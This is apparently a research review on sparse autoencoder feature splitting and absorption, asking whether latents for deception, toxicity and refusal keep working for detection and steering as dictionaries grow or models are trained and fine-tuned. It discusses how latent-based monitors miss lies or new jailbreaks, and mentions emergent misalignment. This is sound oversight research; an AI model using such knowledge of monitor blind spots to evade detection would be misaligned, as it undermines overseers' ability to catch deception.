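|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 130 | 366 | 0.37 |
| 200 | 406 | 1,160 | 0.29 |
| 500 | 215 | 775 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 264 | 0.38 |
| 2,000 | 3 | 0 | – |

The number of high-scoring latents correlates with the number of safety latents the researchers found, so it is a useful proxy. The SAE with 200 active latents had the most of both, although its explanations were the least accurate. Weng and colleagues attribute the higher counts to safety concepts occupying a small part of the activation space, to which the dictionary assigns fewer latents when more are active at once.

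A dictionary can have many safety latents without any one of them being reliable. For example, it might have hundreds of narrow latents for kinds of violence and no general one that covers them all. Researchers could use the pairs to detect this by looking at the best single latent as well as the total, since the best latent's score would be low.

Weng and colleagues' four domains did not include deception, but paired answers like those from the snail game would let their method cover it. They varied the number of active latents and the part of the layer they trained the SAE on, but not the dictionary size.

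### Following one latent through several dictionaries

None of these studies follows one deception or harm latent across dictionaries of different sizes and measures its recall, and no other published study appears to have done so. We therefore don't know whether such latents keep detecting their targets as a dictionary grows. The spelling experiments give some reason to expect losses, but we can't predict from them how large the losses would be.

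Researchers could measure this with existing tools. They would need a frozen network, SAEs of several sizes trained the same way, and a set of lies with matching true answers. For each dictionary, they would measure the recall of the best single latent, the recall of that latent together with related ones, and the performance of a probe on the reconstructions.

Suppose the best deception latent in a small dictionary fires on 80 of 100 lies, but the best one in a larger dictionary fires on only 30. If related latents in the larger dictionary fire on another 50, the old category has been divided, and an overseer can restore the detection rule by adding those latents to it. If the related latents fire on only 5 more but the probe still detects the lies, the information is in latents that nobody has connected with deception. Adding more related latents would then help little, and the overseer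 would do better to use the probe.

Adding latents can also cause false alarms. If each of 20 latents fires by mistake on 1% of honest answers, independently of the others, at least one of them fires on $1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%$ of honest answers. Recall doesn't count these false alarms, so a study that reported only recall would make the set of latents look better than it is.

Each size would also need several training runs, because two dictionaries of the same size can differ by chance in which rare concepts they include. The test should include kinds of lies that weren't used to choose the latents. In the DeepMind experiment, 20 latents seemed sufficient until the researchers tested them on new jailbreaks.

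## Do the finer features still control the behaviour?

An overseer may want to change a behaviour as well as detect it. A latent that fails to fire in many of the cases it should detect can still be useful for changing the behaviour, because steering can add or subtract the latent's decoder direction whether or not it fires.

In the toy model of absorption, an input with both features has the activation $w_0 + w_1$, but only the child's latent fires. Ablating that latent removes both features. The parent latent's direction is still $w_0$, so subtracting it leaves $w_1$. Steering can therefore still suppress the general concept alone.

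After a complete split, each finer latent points partly in the general direction and partly in one of its own, so no latent has just the general direction any more. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (Goyal, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on whether this weakens control.

### Steering away from toxic language

They used open-source SAEs for GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. To find toxicity latents, they ran a sequence of profane, vulgar and derogatory terms through each model and listed the latents that fired most strongly and those that fired on the most tokens. They then discarded latents whose automatic labels seemed irrelevant, which left three to eight per layer for each criterion.

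The models continued 1,199 prompts from a collection designed to provoke toxic text, and a classifier scored the toxicity of each continuation. In the main method, constant steering, the researchers subtracted a latent's direction $d$ at every token:

$$x' = x - s\,a_{\max}\,d$$

Here $a_{\max}$ is the latent's highest activation on the SAE's training data, and $s$ is the steering strength, which ranged from 0.5 to 2.5.

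Ablating toxicity latents lowered average toxicity by about 0.14 on GPT-2 and by 0.05 to 0.08 on Gemma. Constant steering could lower it much further. On Gemma, toxicity fell to 0.11 at the highest strength, and the text stayed about as fluent as before. On GPT-2, the best latent brought toxicity close to zero, but nearly all the text became incoherent at strengths of 1.5 and above. The incoherence may itself have lowered the scores, so the Gemma results are more informative.

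Goyal and colleagues also tried steering only when a toxicity latent fired, either on the whole input or just on the tokens where it fired. Absorption could weaken this conditional steering, because a latent that fails to fire doesn't trigger it. But they compared dictionary sizes only with constant steering, so that comparison tests the latents' directions and not when they fire.

### The effect of a larger dictionary

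For this comparison, they used Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents at layers 10 and 20. In each dictionary, they steered with one latent at a time and kept the one that reduced toxicity most. Averaged across the five strengths and both layers, toxicity was 0.062 higher with the best latents from the larger dictionary than with those from the smaller one. This gap is about as large as the full effect of ablation on Gemma.

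Next, they summed the decoder directions of the larger dictionary's toxicity latents at each layer, multiplied the sum by the latents' average steering factor, $s\,a_{\max}$, and steered with the result. This reduced the gap to 0.01 without making the text less fluent. They conclude that the toxicity latents had split into narrower ones, and that combining these largely restores control.

A simple geometric example shows why this could work. Let $p$ be the parent direction, with length 1, and suppose it has split into four children:

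$$d_i = 0.6\,p + 0.8\,u_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, 4$$

The $u_i$ also have length 1 and are perpendicular to $p$ and to one another. Each child therefore has length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the parent. The sum of the children is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{4} d_i = 2.4\,p + 0.8\,(u_1 + u_2 + u_3 + u_4)$$

The second part has length $0.8 \times \sqrt{4} = 1.6$, so the whole vector has length $\sqrt{2.4^2 + 1.6^2} \approx 2.88$. Its cosine similarity with the parent is $2.4/2.88 \approx 0.83$.

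| Steering vector | Length | Cosine with parent | Push along parent | Push in other directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One child | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Sum of four children | 2.88 | 0.83 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Sum, rescaled to length 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.55 |

The parts that the children share add up fully, while their separate parts add up more slowly because they point in different directions. So for the same push along the parent direction, the sum moves the activation half as far in other directions as a single child does. With more children, the sum would point more closely along the parent, reaching a cosine similarity of 0.90 with eight children of the same kind.

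### Is splitting the cause of the gap?

The summed vector pushes four times as hard along the parent direction as one child does, but most of this increase comes from its length. Rescaling it to length 1 reduces its push to 0.83, about 1.4 times that of a child. Goyal and colleagues used the average steering factor but did not rescale the sum, so the sum may have worked better simply because it was stronger.

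Matching the push along the parent direction would separate the two explanations. If all four children in the example had the same maximum activation, a single child at strength 2.0 and the sum at strength 0.5 would both push 1.2 times that maximum along the parent direction. If the two interventions reduced toxicity equally, a stronger push would be enough to explain the improvement. The sum should still have fewer side effects, since it would move the model's activation vector half as far in other directions.

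A second control would also add up the smaller dictionary's toxicity latents. Goyal and colleagues compared a sum from the larger dictionary with a single latent from the smaller one. If summing also helped in the smaller dictionary, the gap between the two sizes might reappear.

The size of the improvement doesn't fit the example perfectly either. At equal maximum activations, the sum of four children would push 2.4 times as hard along the parent direction as the parent latent. Unless the effect levels off, the sum should then have reduced toxicity more than the best latent of the smaller dictionary, but in the experiment it did slightly worse. The real latents may have had components smaller than 0.6 along their common direction, or lower maximum activations than the latent they replaced.

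The finer latents may also not be children of the broader one. Goyal and colleagues searched each dictionary separately for toxicity latents and did not match finer latents to a broader one, either by direction or by the tokens they fire on. The choice of latent matters a lot even within one dictionary. At layer 10 of Gemma, the best latent among those that fired on the most tokens lowered toxicity to 0.11 at the highest strength, while the best among those that fired most strongly lowered it only to 0.32. This 0.21 difference is more than three times the average gap between dictionary sizes, so a slightly worse choice of latents in the larger dictionary could account for the whole gap.

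The evidence is also limited to two dictionary sizes, two layers of one model and one kind of harm, which Goyal and colleagues define as English profanity, vulgarity and derogatory remarks. They report the gap only as an average, so it isn't clear whether it was similar at every strength and layer. Splitting is still a plausible explanation because it predicts both the weaker single latents and the benefit of combining them, but the experiment does not establish it.

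### How splitting dilutes a measured effect

Liu and Deng (2026) make a similar argument in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* to explain why latents in a larger dictionary might appear to do less. They study latents through the network's weights instead of the texts that activate them. For example, they multiply a latent's decoder direction by the weights that turn activations into token predictions, which shows which tokens the latent should make more likely. They also calculate how the direction should affect the next layer's attention, which moves information between tokens.

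Suppose a larger dictionary splits a latent with direction $x$ into two latents with directions $\alpha x$ and $(1-\alpha)x$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. Ignoring normalisation, the score is linear in the direction, so the two latents score $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$ times as much as the original. Both may fall below a threshold that the original passed, even though their combined effect is the same as the original's.

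Liu and Deng offer this as one possible reason for a difference between two models. About 54% of the latents in their Gemma 2 9B dictionaries passed a test for focusing attention on a few others, but only about 10% did in Llama 3.1 8B, whose dictionaries were twice as large. They did not test this explanation, and the models and SAEs differ in other ways. In a larger dictionary, each latent also competes with more others in Liu and Deng's simulated attention.

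The argument also leaves out the step in their own method that normalises each decoder direction before calculating its effect on attention. Because of this step, a latent with direction $\alpha x$ would get the same score as one with direction $x$. Dilution requires the finer latents to point in different directions, as the four children do. After normalisation, a child would still contribute only 0.6 times the parent's part of the score, plus a contribution from its own separate direction.

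Individual latents can still have clear effects. Liu and Deng ablated latents whose predicted tokens had a coherent meaning, such as variants of "freezing". At the layers they tested, ablating one typically changed the score of its top token by 0.8 to 7.1, compared with about 0.1 or less for other latents of similar size. Toxicity involves many words, so one latent may control a particular insult without controlling toxicity.

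Dilution can also mislead researchers who look for important latents by ablating them one at a time. If ablating a parent latent lowers average toxicity by 0.08, and four children share this effect equally, then ablating any one child lowers it by only 0.02. A search for effects above 0.05 would miss all four.

The average does not show how the children share the effect. They might all fire on every toxic prompt and each contribute a quarter of the effect, or each might produce the full effect on a different quarter of the prompts. Results for individual prompts would distinguish the two cases. In either case, ablating all four together should recover most of the effect, although effects in a real network may not add up exactly.

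### Which latents steer reliably?

Evidence from refusals suggests that larger dictionaries don't always make individual latents weaker. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) selected latents that fired more often on safety-related prompts than on neutral text and whose directions changed the model's output. They added each direction to the activations and recorded the smallest coefficient that raised the refusal rate on 100 prompts by at least 10 percentage points.

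A test at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B compared 100 latents from a 16,000-latent dictionary with 100 from a 65,000-latent one. Among latents that reached the target, the average coefficient was 3.39 for both dictionaries. Even at the highest coefficient, 12% of the latents from the smaller dictionary and 11% from the larger one failed to reach the target.

This result does not contradict the one on toxicity. Khan and colleagues averaged over many latents, while Goyal and colleagues compared only the best ones. Khan and colleagues also increased a behaviour instead of suppressing one, and tested only a few coefficients, so they could have missed small differences. For example, a latent that needed a coefficient of 2.1 and one that needed 2.9 would both count as 3. Their classifier also detected only 57.5% of refusals. Still, the result is evidence against a general rule that larger dictionaries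 have weaker latents.

Within a dictionary, latents differed in how easily they steered the model. Khan and colleagues measured how crowded a latent's neighbourhood was by taking its average cosine similarity with the 50 nearest decoder directions. In Gemma, latents in crowded neighbourhoods generally needed smaller steering coefficients. The correlation between crowding and the coefficient was −0.29 in the smaller dictionary and −0.44 in the larger one, and it reached −0.55 in Gemma 2 9B.

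They suggest that steering one latent also recruits its neighbours, which add to the effect. However, steering adds only that latent's direction to the network, which contains no SAE latents that could amplify it. A more likely explanation is that crowded latents share a direction the network uses for refusal. In the example with four children, any two have a cosine similarity of $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$, which comes entirely from the parent direction. If a latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with the parent, and the rest of its direction were unrelated to the children's, its similarity with each child would be 0.06. Crowding could therefore indirectly measure how much of the parent direction a latent has kept. In support of this, the neighbours of the easiest latents to steer with were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average refusal direction as the neighbours of the hardest.

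The pattern disappeared at a late layer of Gemma 2 2B. It partly reversed in Qwen3-8B, where latents in crowded neighbourhoods were more likely to never reach the target.

### Side effects

A latent that steers with a small coefficient may still disturb other behaviour. This concern dates back to at least 2024, when O'Brien and colleagues used SAE latents to make a language model refuse harmful prompts. Duan (2026) reports in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* that this kind of steering improved the targeted safety behaviour but degraded unrelated abilities.

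Goyal and colleagues found that steering changed scores on seven benchmarks only slightly, even at the highest strength. The largest drop was about 6%, for GPT-2 on a reading task. But GPT-2's text was almost entirely incoherent at that strength, so a steered model's benchmark scores can stay stable even when it can no longer write coherently.

Duan measured the side effects of steering with 300 latents in each of four models. Duan added each latent's direction at the last token of a text, then recorded how consistently this changed the model's predictions across texts and how many latents at a later layer it disturbed. Statistics available before steering could partly predict both measurements.

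In GPT-2, crowding was the best single predictor of how many latents were disturbed, with a correlation of 0.47. If this also holds where crowded latents steer easily, the latents that need the least force may also have the most side effects. But the evidence for easy steering comes mainly from Gemma, where Duan found that crowding was a much weaker predictor of disturbance, so nobody has yet shown both effects together.

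Duan also tested whether the predictions could help choose latents with fewer side effects. On Llama 3.1 8B, with dictionaries of about 32,000 latents, the chosen latents disturbed fewer other latents for the same effect on the output, but their effects were no more consistent across texts. With 128,000 latents, side effects were still predictable, but choosing latents this way worked less reliably. The benefit was now greater consistency rather than fewer side effects, and it appeared only with a different set of statistics. An overseer who has found latents with few side effects in one dictionary would therefore need to test again after enlarging it.

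### Comparison with simpler methods

Constant steering at strengths of 1.5 and above reduced Gemma's toxicity more than all five methods Goyal and colleagues compared it with, including prompting and two forms of fine-tuning. The comparison somewhat favours steering, because they reported results for whichever latent worked best. Ablation did worse than LM-Steer, a method based on word embeddings, and direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts.

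Across the wider literature, SAE steering has few clear advantages over simpler forms of steering. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) use published results to rate methods for adapting language models on eight criteria. One of the simpler methods takes the difference between the activations for two contrasting sets of prompts, such as harmless and toxic ones, and uses it as the steering direction. They rate this method as more reliable than dictionary-based steering, which includes SAE steering, and as needing less computation and data. Dictionary-based steering rates higher only on generalisation to new settings.

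The difference method also avoids the problem of splitting for a single named behaviour, because its direction doesn't depend on any dictionary. Suppose each toxic prompt contains one of the four children at the same strength, all four are equally common, and the harmless prompts are otherwise similar. The average difference is one quarter of the sum of the children, so it points in the same direction as the summed vector. But the direction does depend on the examples. If 70% of the toxic prompts contained the first child and 10% each of the others, its cosine similarity with the parent would fall from 0.83 to 0.72.

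SAE latents are more useful than a single difference vector for all toxic text when an overseer wants to treat kinds of toxicity differently. For example, the overseer could use them to suppress slurs while allowing mild swearing, which the single vector could not do. Splitting makes such a rule easier to write, even if it makes a rule against all toxic text harder to enforce with one latent.

### When does a group of latents keep the role?

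A group of finer latents can keep the parent latent's effect on behaviour even if no single member does. Together, the finer latents must fire on the cases the parent covered, and turning them up or off must change behaviour as doing the same to the parent did. To test this, researchers should intervene on the group and the parent with matched strength and check that the group intervention does not cause more side effects. They should also test random groups of the same size, since changing many latents at once can alter a model's behaviour for unrelated reasons.

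Labels alone are not enough to identify the group. Latents with labels about deception mostly failed to stop the lies in the snail game, and the "short" latent controlled a first-letter answer that its label did not mention.

As long as the network stays frozen, an overseer can keep the old dictionary and go on using the parent latent exactly as before. The rule needs rewriting only if the new dictionary replaces the old one. Let $g_i = d_i \cdot p$ be the cosine similarity between child $i$ and the parent direction, which the overseer can take from the old dictionary or estimate with a probe. A rule that applied when the parent fired above a threshold $t$ could then become

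$$\sum_i g_i z_i > t$$

With four children each weighted 0.6 and a threshold of 2.0, a child firing alone triggers the rule only if its activation exceeds 3.33. Two children firing at 2.0 each also trigger it, because their weighted total is 2.4. Testing each child separately against 3.33 would miss this case.

A rule that ablated the parent latent should remove only what the children contribute along the parent direction:

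$$x' = x - \Big(\sum_i g_i z_i\Big)\,p$$

Ablating the children completely would also remove the information that distinguishes them. If one child fired at 3.33, ablating it would remove 2.0 along the parent direction, as intended, but also 2.67 along the child's own direction.

The simplest way to steer is to keep using $p$. If the overseer has only the children, they can divide the children's sum by $\sum_i g_i$, which is 2.4 in the example. The result pushes as far along the parent direction as $p$ does, but also pushes by about 0.67 in other directions.

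Each number $g_i$ measures how much of the old concept a finer latent carries, so together the numbers form a simple translation map. They are reliable only if the parent direction represents the concept well and the list of children is complete. If the overseer leaves out a kind of toxicity, its latent adds nothing to the sum, however strongly it fires.

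## Does a network that learns finer concepts behave like a growing dictionary?

The main objection to dictionary growth as a model of ontology refinement is that the network itself doesn't change. When researchers replace an SAE of 16,000 latents with one of 65,000, the language model keeps the same weights and gives the same answer to every prompt. De Blanc's agent, by contrast, adopts a new model of the world and plans with it, so its predictions change and its actions may change too. Comparing SAEs of different sizes can't show whether a goal survives a change of world model, because the network's behaviour stays the same throughout.

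One reply is that an overseer who states rules in terms of latents still has to translate them for the new dictionary, even if the agent has nothing to translate. The overseer can run both dictionaries on the same text and find the tokens on which the old and new rules disagree. It helps that the network is frozen, because any disagreement must then come from the dictionaries or the translation.

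To study the agent's problem, however, researchers need networks whose own concepts change. This happens during pretraining, when a language model first learns to predict text, and perhaps during fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a smaller set of examples.

### Broad distinctions first

Children generally learn broad distinctions, such as animals versus plants, before finer ones, and simulated neural networks do the same. Psychologists call this pattern progressive differentiation. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) explain the pattern in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, using a network simple enough to solve exactly. The network receives an item, such as a canary, and predicts its properties through two layers of weights with no nonlinear function between them.

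They break the correlations between items and properties into modes. Each mode pairs a distinction among the items with the properties that go with it, and has a strength $s$ in the data. If the network starts with small random weights, the strength $a$ with which it has learned a mode follows an equation equivalent to

$$\tau\,\frac{da}{dt} = 2a\,(s - a)$$

where $\tau$ sets the speed of learning. The factor $a$ appears because each layer's updates depend on the other layer's weights. A mode therefore grows slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off at $s$. Growing from a small value $\varepsilon$ to within $\varepsilon$ of $s$ takes about

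$$t \approx \frac{\tau}{s}\ln\frac{s}{\varepsilon}$$

so the network learns stronger modes sooner. With only one layer of weights, it would learn all modes at nearly the same time.

Suppose the items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own, such as flying for the canary. Apart from a common scale factor, the mode that all four share has strength $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$, the animal–plant mode $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$, and the bird–fish and tree–flower modes 1 each. If each mode starts at a strength of 0.01, the network needs about $2.1\tau$ to learn the shared mode, $3.0\tau$ for the animal–plant mode, and $4.6\tau$ for the other two.

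The network keeps the broad distinction when it learns the finer one. In the hidden layer, each item has one coordinate per mode, and learning to tell birds from fish adds a coordinate without changing the animal–plant one. A rule that used the animal–plant coordinate would still apply to the canary. This training doesn't reward absorption, because the loss depends only on prediction errors, not on how many coordinates are active. If the network dropped the animal–plant mode, it would make mistakes about which items move.

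The network can still make errors while it is learning. In the example, its prediction that a salmon can fly rises to 0.25 with the shared mode and to 0.5 with the animal–plant mode, then falls to 0 after it learns the bird–fish mode. Saxe and colleagues call such temporary errors illusory correlations. Before learning the bird–fish mode, an agent might apply a rule about flying animals to fish, even though its data and its rule had not changed.

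*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) extends the argument to language models. The paper starts from a table of which words can follow which contexts, and shows that an idealised model organises its representations along the table's modes. In its example, contexts about animals have a particular sign on one coordinate, those about mammals also have a particular sign on a second, and those about felines on a third. Translating "feline" back into "animal" therefore only requires ignoring the second and third coordinates.

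Both results depend on strong simplifications. Saxe and colleagues assume data with a clear hierarchy. Zhao and Thrampoulidis let each context's representation vary freely during training and assume at least as many dimensions as words in the vocabulary. Real language models have far fewer dimensions, so a new concept may have to share space with an old one.

### Following features through pretraining

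To follow a real model's features, researchers compare checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Separate SAEs would give each checkpoint its own list of latents, and matching the lists is unreliable. A crosscoder is a variant of the SAE that learns one dictionary for all checkpoints. If $x_c$ is the activation for a token at checkpoint $c$, the crosscoder computes

$$z = \sigma\Big(\sum_c W_{\text{enc}}^{c}\,x_c + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_c = W_{\text{dec}}^{c}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}^{c}$$

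where $\sigma$ is an activation function such as ReLU. The checkpoints share the activations $z$, but latent $i$ has a separate decoder direction $d_i^c$ at each one. The sparsity penalty rises with $z_i\|d_i^c\|$, so training shrinks a latent's direction towards zero at checkpoints where it isn't needed. The length of $d_i^c$ therefore indicates how strong the feature is at checkpoint $c$.

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, open language models with many published checkpoints. Some features were present in the untrained network and later faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000, and most of these were present in more than 60% of the checkpoints. A feature that forms at step 1,000 can appear in at most 66% of the checkpoints, because 11 of the 32 come earlier,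 so most of these features lasted almost to the end of training.

Their directions were less stable. After step 1,000, most were nearly perpendicular to their earlier directions, and they kept turning slowly. An overseer who kept using a direction from an early checkpoint could lose track of a concept that the network still had, which cannot happen when only the dictionary grows.

Features that peaked later tended to be more complex, though the correlation was only 0.31 in a sample of 100. In sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", a feature for plural nouns and a more specific one for plural subjects both helped the model choose the right verb form. Three other features each contributed most to the choice at different times. One marked phrases such as "near the desk", and two marked where such phrases end. The main features behind a behaviour can therefore change while the behaviour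 continues.

A larger crosscoder can also split a concept over time. Ge and colleagues found three latents that all fire on long passages of repeated text, each during a different period of training. Across dictionaries of 6,144 to 98,304 latents, the larger ones had more latents for this concept, but after step 2,000 almost exactly one of them was active at each checkpoint. A rule that used only the first latent would stop working when the second took over. Ge and colleagues describe such cases as rare and suggest that the network gradually refines the conditions under which the feature fires. The number of latents depends on the dictionary's size, so it doesn't show how many times the concept changed.

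### When specific features come before general ones

*Crosscoding Through Time* seems to show the reverse of progressive differentiation. In this work, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) compared checkpoints of three models with about 1 billion parameters each. They estimated how much ablating latent $i$ would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb at each checkpoint, its indirect effect $\text{IE}_i^c$, and calculated each checkpoint's share of the total:

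$$\text{RelIE}_{i}^{c} = \frac{|\text{IE}_i^{c}|}{\sum_{c'} |\text{IE}_i^{c'}|}$$

The Pythia comparison used checkpoints after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of text. A latent that fires on the word fragment "-ans" had 53%, 33% and 15% of its effect at the three checkpoints, so it mattered most at the start. A latent for plural nouns that describe people had 2%, 68% and 30%, and one for prepositions had 99% of its effect at the last checkpoint.

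Early in training, some latents in the multilingual model BLOOM responded to a grammatical role in only one language. By the last checkpoint, the most important latents for different languages overlapped more, especially for languages written in the Latin alphabet. If a feature for English main verbs merges into one for main verbs in general, a rule that depends on it will start to apply to French too. Absorption causes the opposite problem, in which a rule stops applying to some cases.

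These findings don't contradict Saxe and colleagues, who predict that networks learn patterns in order of strength, not abstraction. Broad categories are the strongest patterns in a tidy table of animals and plants, but in ordinary text the frequencies of single words and word pairs are very strong patterns too. Ge and colleagues found that Pythia learned these frequencies before most of its features formed. The evidence from Bayazit and colleagues is limited because they labelled only the ten most important latents at each checkpoint and used one dictionary size.

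### Concepts that do not yet affect the output

A network may learn a distinction before its answers reflect it. A language model scores each possible next token $v$ by multiplying its final activation $h$ by a vector $w_v$ for that token. Both change during training. If they are $h$ and $w_v$ at one checkpoint and $h'$ and $w_v'$ at a later one, the score changes by

$$(h' - h)\cdot w_v + h'\cdot(w_v' - w_v)$$

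The first term is zero if the activation doesn't change, and the second is zero if the token's vector doesn't change. The vectors $w_v$ together form the readout. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) separated the readout's development from that of the activations. At step 512 of training Pythia-6.9B, a probe could classify a sentence's subject as singular or plural from $h$ almost perfectly, while the model's accuracy at choosing between verb forms was still at chance.

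One experiment compared small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. The faster it learned, the sooner the outputs caught up with a probe on a simpler task, and the final losses were nearly the same. Each model had 31 million parameters and was trained only once, so the result may not hold for larger models. But it shows that an overseer who watches only behaviour could think a model learned a new concept later than it did.

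He and colleagues also fitted crosscoders to the readout's weights. In 20 of 21 dictionaries for Pythia models, the main reorganisation fell in the same early period, between about steps 512 and 1,600. The share of features that faded early was much less stable. It was 24% in the main dictionary for Pythia-1B, but 0.02% in one that left out the checkpoints before step 256. Conclusions about when a change happened can therefore be safer than conclusions about how many features it removed.

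### Old features with new uses

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour greatly without giving it many new concepts. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) compared six base models with their chat versions, which were further trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. SAEs trained on the base models could still reconstruct the chat models' activations, with unexplained variance only about 7% to 8% higher.

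But the chat models used the dictionary differently. On the 13% to 17% of tokens where the two models' activations differed most, they shared only about 18 to 67 of their 100 active latents, or 10% to 50% of the latents active in either model. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that the features stay but start to fire in other contexts.

Their main example is refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They defined the refusal direction as the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests, and tried to rebuild it from the 64 base-model latents that responded most selectively to harmful requests. They chose these latents twice, once from the chat model's activations and once from the base model's, and only five appeared in both sets.

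| Measure | Latents chosen on chat model | Latents chosen on base model |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity with the refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Safe answers to harmful requests after removing the rebuilt direction | about 10% | about 70% |
| Refusals of harmless requests after adding it | about 50% | under 5% |

The chat model therefore seems to refuse partly through features that the base model already had but didn't use in this way. However, a cosine similarity of 0.51 accounts for only about a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length. The rest could contain a new feature, and a dictionary trained on the base model would have no latent for it. The two models also received differently formatted prompts, which could partly explain why different latents fired.

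Emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad answer makes a model behave badly in general, is a clearer example of old features with new uses. In 2025, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that GPT-4o already had latents for "misaligned personas", including toxic and sarcastic ones, and that this fine-tuning made them more active. In a partial replication, researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on bad medical advice. Ablating ten related latents in one layer then substantially reduced the bad behaviour but didn't eliminate it. Fine-tuning on good medical advice also made many of these latents more active, though to a lesser degree, so greater activity alone is not a reliable sign of misalignment.

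Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior without splitting any concept. A latent for cruel characters might fire on the same kinds of text as before, even though the model has become more likely to play such a character. A translation map would match the concept to itself, so an overseer who checked only the map would conclude that nothing had changed.

### The same fine-tuning through three dictionaries

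Dictionary size can affect conclusions about what fine-tuning changed. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B IT separately on four tasks and examined each resulting model with frozen SAEs of about 16,000, 65,000 and 262,000 latents. The model's activations before and after fine-tuning always had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96. The SAE latent activations differed much more, with a similarity as low as 0.56 in the largest dictionary. This gap appeared at all three sizes and was widest in the deepest layer tested.

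Both results can be true because activations may share a large constant part that an SAE subtracts. For example, the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99. Without the shared 10, they are perpendicular and could activate entirely different latents. A large change in the latents therefore doesn't prove that the network's concepts have changed as much.

Chopra then moved activations along the main directions in which fine-tuning had changed them, and recorded which latents switched on or off most often. A language model sorted these latents by their labels. The table shows how many of the latents at layer 22 seemed unrelated to any of the assistant's abilities.

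| Fine-tuning task | 16,000 latents | 65,000 latents | 262,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software tools | 17 of 40 | 13 of 50 | 6 of 50 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Solving maths problems | 11 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 3 of 20 |
| Judging whether one sentence implies another | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

In the first three tasks, fine-tuning appears to disturb fewer unrelated concepts when researchers use a larger dictionary. Chopra suggests that larger dictionaries separate concepts that smaller ones mix together. The fourth task and the results at layer 7 don't follow this pattern, and some differences are only one or two latents.

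Chopra also concludes that safety training mostly affects early layers, because 30 latents switched at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22. But the analysis always kept ten latents for each unusual direction of change, and there were three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The totals therefore don't measure how many latents safety training affected.

### Causes, parents and behaviour

Pretraining resembles de Blanc's problem more closely than dictionary growth does, because a network learns a distinction when doing so improves its predictions. A dictionary gains latents because a researcher adds them, and its training objective may favour splits that the network doesn't use. Concepts could still appear in a similar order in both, since frequent concepts get their own latents in smaller dictionaries and Saxe and colleagues' network learns the strongest patterns first. Researchers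 could test this by checking whether the concepts that appear late in Pythia's training also need the largest dictionaries at its final checkpoint.

The two processes seem to differ more in what happens to the parent concept. In the theories of pretraining, the parent keeps its own coordinate, whereas in an ordinary SAE it often loses some or all of its cases to its children. The crosscoder results fit the theories in that most features persist, but none of these studies followed a parent while its children formed. A crosscoder also has a sparsity penalty, so it might show absorption that had not occurred in the network. A better test would be to train a probe for the parent concept at each checkpoint and measure whether it starts to miss a child's cases once that child has formed.

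As a network changes, its behaviour doesn't reliably follow the refinement of its concepts. Pythia could distinguish singular from plural subjects before its choice of verbs reflected the difference, and the misaligned models behaved differently without needing any finer concepts. Growing a dictionary can't reproduce either case, because it leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Anyone overseeing a model during training therefore also has to measure how strongly each concept is active and how it affects the output, even if the dictionary stays the same.
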